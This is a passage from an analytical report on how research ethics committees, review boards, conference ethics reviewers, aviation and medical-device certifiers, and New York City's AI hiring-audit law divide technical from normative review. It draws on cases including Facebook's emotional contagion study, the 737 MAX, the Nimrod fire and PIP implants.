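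One committee objected that a trial of a cream would deny the placebo group a proven treatment for no clear purpose. Another complained that a study had a statistical power of only 45%, so it would probably miss a real effect of the size the researchers were looking for. According to the application form, that study had already passed an internal review, a review within a company and an independent external review.

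Scientific problems were also more common in the applications that failed. Committees raised them in all 23 applications they refused outright and in 24 of the 26 (92%) they refused after a provisional decision, compared with 51 of the 85 (60%) they approved after a provisional decision.

Angell and colleagues deliberately used an unrepresentative sample. They left out applications that committees approved at once, which made up about 15% of decisions, and added extra refusals to have enough to study. The 74% is therefore a poor estimate of how often committees question the science across all applications. The comparison between 92% and 60% is less affected, because collecting more refusals does not in itself change the share of refusals that mention science. But the comparison does not show that the scientific problems caused the refusals, since a carelessly designed study may well have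 a poor consent form too.

The letters also do not show whether the committees were right. Angell and colleagues did not read the applications, and they point out that scientists would often disagree about a sample size or the wording of a questionnaire. The cream trial is a strong case for letting ethics committees discuss science, but a dispute about whether a survey needs 80 people or 120 is a much weaker one, even if the committee describes the smaller number as a harm to participants.

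British ethics committees evidently kept doing technical review after the rules assigned it to others. Britain is therefore a poor test of a strict split, because nobody can know how many flaws the committees would have let through if they had followed the rules.

The committees had some reason not to rely on the earlier reviews, because they rarely saw them. According to the Health Research Authority, British committees considered 8,061 applications in the year from July 2009, and only 335, or 4%, seemed to include an independent scientific review. For trials of medicines, the figure was 25 out of 1,024. Many of the other studies had probably received some kind of review. When one committee's coordinator checked 25 applications, he found independent reviews with only five, but 19 of the forms reported an internal review. Researchers had to state what kind of review had taken place, but did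 not necessarily have to attach the review itself.

A committee in this position cannot judge whether a review was adequate or learn of any doubts the reviewer expressed. Suppose a scientific reviewer of the head lice trial had written that the single dose was an acceptable weakness. The ethics committee might have disagreed that it was acceptable, but it would have learned from the form only that a review existed. The figures do not measure how often findings were lost in this way, but they show that it could easily happen.

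The current rules still separate the two reviews, though less sharply. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which took effect on 28 April, committees are "not expected" to reconsider the quality of the science. That remains the responsibility of the sponsor, the organisation in overall charge of the study. Committees can take assurance from knowing that a study has a sponsor and has had an appropriate level of scientific review, and they take the information they receive on trust. But they may also consult an expert and give an opinion on any other issue they think relevant to the balance of risks and benefits. A committee that noticed the single dose of shampoo could therefore probably object to it, though Dawson and Yentis wanted committees to be required to do so.

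The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation requires both scientific and ethical review. As *Redundant trials can be prevented* explains, it allows ethics committees to consider a trial's methods and relevance but does not require them to. Member states decide whether their committees do so.

### What US review boards leave out

The US counterpart of an ethics committee is an institutional review board. The main federal regulation, known as the Common Rule, gives these boards part of the scientific review that British rules assign elsewhere. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a board must check that a study minimises risk by using procedures consistent with sound research design. Every board needs at least one member with mainly scientific concerns and at least one with mainly nonscientific concerns.

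A board with this wider remit may still not use it well. The Health Research Authority describes two deaths, discussed by Savulescu, in studies that institutional review boards had approved. In one case a thorough literature search would have revealed the danger, and in the other a scientific review might have shown that the treatment was inappropriate. These boards already had to consider research design, so separating science from ethics does not obviously explain what they missed.

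The Common Rule's clearest limit on a board's review concerns the later use of research findings. Section 46.111(a)(2) requires a board to decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But the board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks it is responsible for. A board can therefore weigh the value of new knowledge, but not the harm that people might later do with it.

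Suppose the company with the chatbot for teenagers asks a university to find out which phrases keep lonely users talking longest. The researchers recruit 200 teenagers with their parents' consent, limit each session to an hour and offer counselling afterwards. A board can weigh the distress and inconvenience to those 200. It should not count the possibility that the company will use the most effective phrases in a product for two million others, even if every member thinks of it.

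Two sensible reasons support the exclusion. Boards know much more about consent forms and side effects than about how a discovery will change society in ten years. And if they could refuse studies because of possible effects on policy, they could also block research whose conclusions they expected to dislike. A board that opposed longer prison sentences, for example, might never approve a study of whether longer sentences reduce crime.

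But the exclusion leaves a question unexamined unless someone else takes it up. The rule allows others to do so, since university officials may reject a study that their board has approved, and Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to consider harms of this kind. Where no such body exists, the gap comes from a limit on normative review, so adding technical expertise to the board would not close it.

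### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. Facebook's software hid a share of the posts containing positive words from some users and a share of those containing negative words from others. In the control groups, it hid posts at random.

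People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a fall of about 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. The reverse happened when the software hid negative posts. The effects were tiny, but the paper provoked a strong reaction. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the book *Bit by Bit*, critics mainly complained that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had given the experiment a meaningful ethical review.

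Three organisations could have reviewed Facebook's experiment, and The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects their statements. Facebook, which ran the experiment, seems to have done some internal review, though it is unclear what this involved. Adam Kramer, who worked there, later said that the company had come a long way since 2012.

Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University and Jamie Guillory was his doctoral student. Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had access only to the results. Cornell described the pair's work as initial discussions, analysis of the results and help with writing the paper. But the paper credits both with designing the research, which makes the board's decision look more debatable.

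The third organisation was the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whose policy required both informed consent and approval by a review board. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, said she had been concerned about the ethics too. But she understood from the researchers that Cornell's board had approved the study, and having chaired such a board for a decade, she judged that the journal should not second-guess it.

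Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, gave a different account of what the researchers had told the journal. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, he quoted them as stating that Cornell's board had found that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. He noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that its methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

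The main failure was that no independent reviewer had the job of deciding, before the experiment began, whether Facebook could try to alter its users' moods without telling them. Cornell's board was responsible for reviewing both research design and ethics, but it reviewed neither because it considered the project to be someone else's research. The division between technical and normative review therefore does not explain the gap, since a single reviewer with a wider remit would have stopped for the same reason.

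Fiske's role was closer to the British problem. She noticed the issue and could have rejected the paper, although by then it was two years too late to protect the users. But she deferred to a review she believed had happened, much as a British committee accepts a line on a form that reports a scientific review. If she had asked to see the board's decision, she would have learned that the board had approved nothing.

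### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A later experiment had an ethics review in advance, but the researchers went ahead against some of its advice. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been testing AI persuasion on its members. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which the forum's rules prohibited. Some of the comments were written as invented characters, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first guessed the other person's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

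An ethics committee in the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the plans in 2024. The university later said the committee had warned that the project would be exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the forum's members, since people who knew they were arguing with a machine might have reacted differently. The researchers checked the comments for harmful content themselves, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when it was over.

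The main failure here was that the committee's advice was overruled. The committee identified the central problems and warned the people who were about to cause them. Combining it with a panel of technical reviewers would have produced the same warning with no more authority. The committee lacked the power of a US board to require changes to a study or refuse to approve it.

According to the moderators, the researchers originally planned to use arguments based on general values, then switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. If so, nobody independent considered whether it was acceptable to profile strangers in order to persuade them, and the cause was again procedural. The Common Rule requires boards to have procedures for ensuring that researchers report proposed changes and wait for approval, except when a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard.

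The public outcry had more effect than the review. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and said the committee would be stricter, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

### Ethics review at machine learning conferences

Much AI research involves no human participants, so it may never go before a review board. Conferences, where researchers in the field publish much of their work, have partly filled this gap. Their reviewers see a study only after it is finished, but they can still influence whether and how it is published.

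NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, separates technical review from ethics review and gives the technical side most of the power. According to its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, ordinary reviewers should consider the conference's code of ethics as well as technical merit. If they see a possible ethical problem, they flag the paper, and ethics reviewers then assess the risks and suggest changes. Only the programme committee, made up of the ordinary reviewers and the people who supervise them, accepts or rejects papers. It rarely rejects one on ethical grounds, and only for gross violations.

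*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for computing conferences in general. A separate ethics committee, smaller and drawn from more disciplines than the programme committee, would consider the papers that reviewers flag. Some security conferences attach heavier consequences to ethical problems. For 2025, USENIX Security required every paper to discuss ethics and warned that papers might be rejected, whatever their scientific value, if their authors failed to address possible harms. It also told authors not to treat a review board's approval as sufficient, because such boards are not expected to understand security research well.

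Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS mostly see papers that technical reviewers flag, which saves a great deal of work. In 2021 the conference received 9,122 papers and had 105 ethics reviewers, so each would have had to read about 87 papers to cover them all. For 2026 it asks ethics reviewers to take no more than five. But if the technical reviewers overlook a problem, it will probably never reach the ethics reviewers.

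A 2021 experiment gives some idea of how dependable the flags are. For *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees, which did not know about the duplication. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reports came out, one set of committees flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

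This is better than chance, since two committees flagging that many papers at random would agree on fewer than one on average. But the handoff is still very unreliable, because 39 of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged would have gone to ethics review under one committee but not the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag.

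Technical reviewers' lack of expertise in ethics may not explain this disagreement. In the same experiment, the committees also had to pick the best papers for special presentations, a task much closer to their expertise. One set chose 29 and the other 25, and again they agreed on only three. Reviewers may be inconsistent whenever they have to pick a few unusual papers out of hundreds. If so, having ethicists do the flagging would not necessarily make it more consistent.

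The experiment did not measure how much harm went unnoticed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same calculation here gives 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169 papers that deserved a flag, of which each set of committees found only about 13%. But the method assumes that every flag was correct and that all the problems were equally easy to spot, and nobody established either. Some of the 39 disputed papers may have been harmless, and both sets of committees may have missed serious problems in other papers. Both sets flagged only three of the same papers, so one more or one fewer would also change the estimate a lot.

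How to class a missed paper depends on what happened to it. If a technical reviewer noticed a problem but decided it was probably not worth flagging, that is a lost finding. The split contributed to the loss, because an ethics reviewer might have pursued the problem. If the technical reviewer noticed nothing, the case is harder to class. Whether the paper had a problem was within the reviewer's remit, so this was not strictly an unasked question, but the people best able to answer it never saw the paper. If the programme committee read a critical ethics review and accepted the paper unchanged, that is overruled advice.

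NeurIPS could estimate how many ethics problems go unflagged by having ethics reviewers read a random sample of 100 unflagged papers. Twenty reviewers could cover the sample by reading five papers each. If they found no serious problems, the inconsistency in flagging would matter much less than it appears to. If they found ten, the conference would have good reason to stop relying on technical reviewers to decide which papers ethics reviewers see.

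## What did accident inquiries find where reviewers checked only compliance?

When ethics reviewers miss a problem in a machine learning paper, usually nobody finds out. A fatal accident or medical scandal leads to inquiries and court cases, which can establish what each reviewer checked. The records of such cases involving an airliner, a military aircraft and a breast implant are therefore better evidence of what reviewers with a narrow remit can miss.

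A product is compliant if it meets the rules that apply to it, and safe if its risks are acceptably low in actual use. Rules are supposed to make compliant products safe, but they can leave out a hazard or rest on a false assumption. An unsafe product can also pass because the reviewer wrongly believed it met the rules, even though the rules themselves may have been good.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

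Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that US regulators first approved in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. False readings also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

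The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had to decide whether the MAX complied with its airworthiness rules. Because the MAX was a modified design, reviewers had to assess only the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing employees did much of this work on the FAA's behalf, under a long-established system of delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to review, but later delegated those too.

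The reviewers' task largely excluded examining the assumptions behind the rules. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond, and manufacturers seem to have based designs on those figures. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to correct without trouble. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer delays.

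The four-second assumption was a factual claim that had become part of a standard. A reviewer who asks only whether a manufacturer followed the guidance has no reason to check whether the guidance is true, so a review limited to compliance can miss questions of fact as well as questions of value. In this case it also missed the value question of whether passengers' lives should depend on the pilots responding quickly whenever one sensor failed.

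Boeing's safety assessment also contained a hidden value judgement. It limited the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure to one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing combined the probability that the system would fail with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. Multiplying the two would let the system fail a thousand times more often and still meet the limit. The review team objected that Boeing had taken the one-in-a-thousand figure from guidance meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating whether a failure was rare enough.

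Several groups were supposed to cover what the compliance check left out. Boeing was responsible for delivering a safe aircraft, an FAA group was supposed to evaluate assumptions about how crews would respond, and an FAA board assessed what training pilots needed. But the information they needed was incomplete or scattered. Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. Boeing never updated the safety assessment to cover the low-speed version. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours after its managers had approved the extension. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the extension.

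The review team concluded that, as systems become more complex, compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had found no non-compliance in the development of MCAS, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review. The House committee, in a report written by its Democratic staff, considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the finding of compliance "mind-boggling", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. When the FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's redesign, it listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues.

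The MAX's compliance is less certain than the committee suggests. Boeing did not assess MCAS against a rule on equipment that flight crews use, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not work out how the autopilot met a current rule. The review team also thought MCAS might be part of a system for identifying stalls. If so, its vulnerability to a single failure would not have met accepted guidance. On most of the aircraft, the alert for disagreement between the two sensors also did not work, although the approved design included a working one.

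Concealment and cost pressure explain much of what the reviewers missed. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who checked compliance for the FAA, and 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

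The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that several safety concerns about MCAS were lost. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and described the result as catastrophic. Four of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 an employee in the same role asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation, but those concerns did not reach the FAA.

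The review team believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded further analysis of MCAS's unusual use of the stabiliser if they had fully understood the system. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA could have requested the analysis in an ordinary compliance review. The narrow remit helps explain why the four-second assumption survived, but missing information seems to have mattered more.

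A wider remit would not necessarily have produced a safer decision. The FAA did have the power to weigh safety against cost when Boeing asked to leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritise simultaneous warnings. It accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

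### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers (Haddon-Cave, 2017). This account comes from a speech by Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

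From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. Those who wrote it had to identify potentially catastrophic hazards, assess them and reduce the risk. BAE Systems, a defence company, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser.

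On paper, this was a much broader task than checking compliance, and it clearly covered the danger of fire. But most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a form to complete rather than an investigation, and did not really try to determine whether the aircraft's risks were acceptable.

Each organisation could assume that another was doing the rest of the work. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed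 representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any reports.

The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave considered this rating plainly wrong and said the team had "outsourced its thinking". He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. BAE Systems had recorded the hazard as open and unclassified before the fire, so his criticism of the unfinished work does not depend on hindsight.

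Separating technical from normative review explains very little of this failure. The project team was responsible for both, as it assessed the remaining hazards and decided whether they were tolerable. It misjudged the risk because it had not established the facts, and a single reviewer who did not read the reports would have done no better.

Poor technical work is the most direct explanation, and BAE Systems' concealment made it harder to correct. Cost pressure also contributed. A 1998 report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. The ministry did not heed it enough, and its logistics organisation then pursued a 20% cut in costs over five years. Haddon-Cave thought this had distracted people from airworthiness.

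QinetiQ's unclear remit mattered because nobody had settled whether the independent adviser should check the analysis or only confirm that the others had done it. MOD's *SMP12* (2007) shows how to divide these jobs for a safety case. Specialists review the document against their own knowledge, an independent auditor confirms that its authors followed the process, and a person with delegated authority approves the result. The auditor could do that job properly without knowing about a hazard such as a hot duct. The procedure was issued after the accident, so it isn't evidence of what QinetiQ thought its duties were in 2004.

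Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases back into the ministry, making them simpler and renaming them "Risk Cases". He treated independence as one of four basic principles, and he did not recommend giving the whole job to one reviewer. According to Defence Equipment & Support, part of the ministry, one of the most significant results of the inquiry was a new Military Aviation Authority to regulate and oversee defence aviation independently.

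### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, used industrial silicone in breast implants, in breach of quality standards. European law required a private certifier, known as a notified body, to check the manufacturers of such devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, which had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design of the implants and monitor the manufacturer.

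This remit did not generally require TÜV to open an implant and test what was inside. The law gave notified bodies some discretion in how they worked, and their practices varied. PIP was responsible for ensuring that the implants it sold matched the approved design, and public authorities could investigate if they suspected that they didn't. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after thousands of women had received the implants.

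Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP breast implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery that PIP had used industrial silicone. PIP had become insolvent, so she sought compensation from TÜV (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court whether a notified body such as TÜV had a general duty to examine devices, inspect business records or make unannounced visits, or at least a duty to do so when it had cause for concern (Henderson Chambers, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, 2017).

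In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to do any of these things, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the requirements. According to the law firm Bristows, the court also held that notified bodies must use their discretion with due diligence, and that the EU directive did not itself make them liable to patients. National courts could still decide under their own law whether TÜV had been careless.

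The French courts disagreed about this for years. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. These decisions are compatible with the European ruling because a certifier with no general duty to make surprise visits can still be negligent in its other work.

European officials had already begun to ask more of certifiers. In a 2013 recommendation, the European Commission noted that notified bodies interpreted their obligations differently and set benchmarks for unannounced audits. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which replaced the old directive in 2021, requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices or of material from the production line.

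The narrow remit explains more in this case than in the other two. Nobody responsible for checking PIP routinely compared the silicone in its implants with the silicone in its documents, although a laboratory could have answered this simple factual question. Fraud was still the main cause, since PIP chose to use the wrong material. A dishonest manufacturer can also prepare good samples for a visit it expects. The French finding of negligence suggests that TÜV also did its existing job poorly. PIP's wish to save money may explain the fraud, but not why the checks failed to detect it.

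This gap arose because TÜV's technical remit was too narrow, and the new regulation widened it. The division between technical and normative review was not the cause. Everyone agreed that industrial silicone did not belong in breast implants, so an ethics board would have had nothing to add. The implants were also never compliant. TÜV had certified a quality system and a design, which many patients could easily have mistaken for a check on the implants themselves.

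### What carries over to AI

The three cases do not show how often checking only compliance leads to harm, because nobody holds an accident inquiry when an aircraft flies safely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and credited the certification process with a major role in this record. Compliance is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is safe, although it did not ensure that MCAS was safe.

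AI developers have far fewer settled standards and no comparable record connecting a passed test with low harm in use. A chatbot found to meet its standard may only have passed a test plan its own company wrote. Reviewers can also find it harder to call an AI product defective. PIP used silicone that the rules didn't allow, but the chatbot that fostered attachment in teenagers broke no written rule.

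The review team argued that rules are more likely to miss dangerous situations as systems become more complex and interact in ways that nobody foresees. This applies at least as much to AI. Regulators can list most of the conditions in which an airliner will fly, but they are much less likely to be able to list everything that millions of people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

Some of the practical failures could happen at an AI company in much the same way. Boeing's safety assessment described an earlier version of MCAS than the one it sold, and a company can just as easily test a chatbot and change its instructions a month later. PIP's documents described a different product from the one it sold. A reviewer can guard against both problems by testing samples of the system customers actually use, without having the authority to decide whether its risks are acceptable.

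The four-second assumption is harder to guard against, because the reviewers needed permission to question the standard itself. The chatbot's testers would have needed the same permission to question a test plan that used only single messages.

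## What do audits of AI systems leave unasked?

Auditors of hiring software in New York City have to measure how a tool treats different groups of people, but no result counts as a failure. The people who checked the 737 MAX and the PIP implants at least worked to a standard that a product could fail.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

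### The impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 80 of the men and 60 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The women's impact ratio is therefore 30 / 40, or 0.75. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

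Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators have long used, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may discriminate unlawfully and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold or any other. The city's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. In one worked example in the final rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with the audit requirement.

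The employer has to decide whether a low ratio means it is breaking federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws. The department passes candidates' discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can also investigate, and candidates can sue. But none of these bodies has to read the published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that one regulator demands figures about conduct that another judges, and that the EEOC would normally see such figures only after a complaint. Regulators could easily overlook a ratio of 0.75, even though anyone can read it on the employer's website.

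Federal action has also become less certain. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, complains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate.

There are good reasons not to let the auditor pass or fail a tool on this number. A low ratio can be lawful if the employer can justify the practice, and a table of selection rates contains no information about the job. The ratio can also be unstable for small groups. In another of the rule's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90, so a single selection would determine whether the tool met a strict threshold of 0.8.

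To deal with small numbers, the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The omission is statistically defensible, but the audits therefore provide the least information about some of the groups with the most reason to worry.

A tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.0 for every large group, so even a ratio of 1.0 does not show that a tool selects qualified applicants. Burrows says that civil rights law evaluates any screening device on whether it measures what the job requires, but a Local Law 144 audit does not have to check this. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the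 auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

Combining data from different jobs can also hide discrimination. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for nursing jobs, and the same numbers apply for engineering jobs. A tool selects 45 women and 25 men as nurses, and 25 women and 45 men as engineers. In each job, the less favoured sex has an impact ratio of 0.56, but the combined ratio is 1.0. The city allows several employers to pool their data even if they used the tool for different types of job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

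### How employers and the city applied the law

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

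The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different legal duties, and outsiders cannot tell which of them the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

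Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8. But when Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*, some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help someone who sues them, and the law lets them decide whether they have to publish.

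The interviews also showed that auditors' technical work depended heavily on the people under audit. Auditors often had to persuade the software's vendor to supply data, which the law didn't require it to do. One said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half of the US population is. The rules forbid employers to infer such data, and a ratio calculated from invented data would be meaningless no matter who judged it.

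The auditors also disagreed about what their job included. Their legal duty ended with the report, but some helped clients reduce the bias they found, while others thought giving advice was incompatible with independence. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who later collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits, note that even some auditors do not regard these audits as holistic evaluations of hiring tools.

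The department that enforces the law did not make up for these gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one call in which the helpline advised the caller to complain to the employer.

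The Comptroller's figures mainly concern poor technical review. The 17 potential problems included doubts about auditors' independence, data and methods, all within the department's remit. Its commissioner had told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department rarely consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

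The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. That may change, since by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in preparation for tougher enforcement. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for deciding whether 0.75 is acceptable.

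Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The law gives courts a standard to apply but, unlike New York's, does not require an audit. A state that adopted both rules would still have to decide how to measure discrimination.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

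An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. Other measures count the tool's mistakes, and a tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Suppose a city uses a tool to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Serious errors occur in 20% of group A's applications and 10% of group B's. For both groups, the tool flags 80% of the applications with serious errors and 10% of those without.

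| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a serious error | 200 | 100 |
| Applications without one | 800 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 47% |

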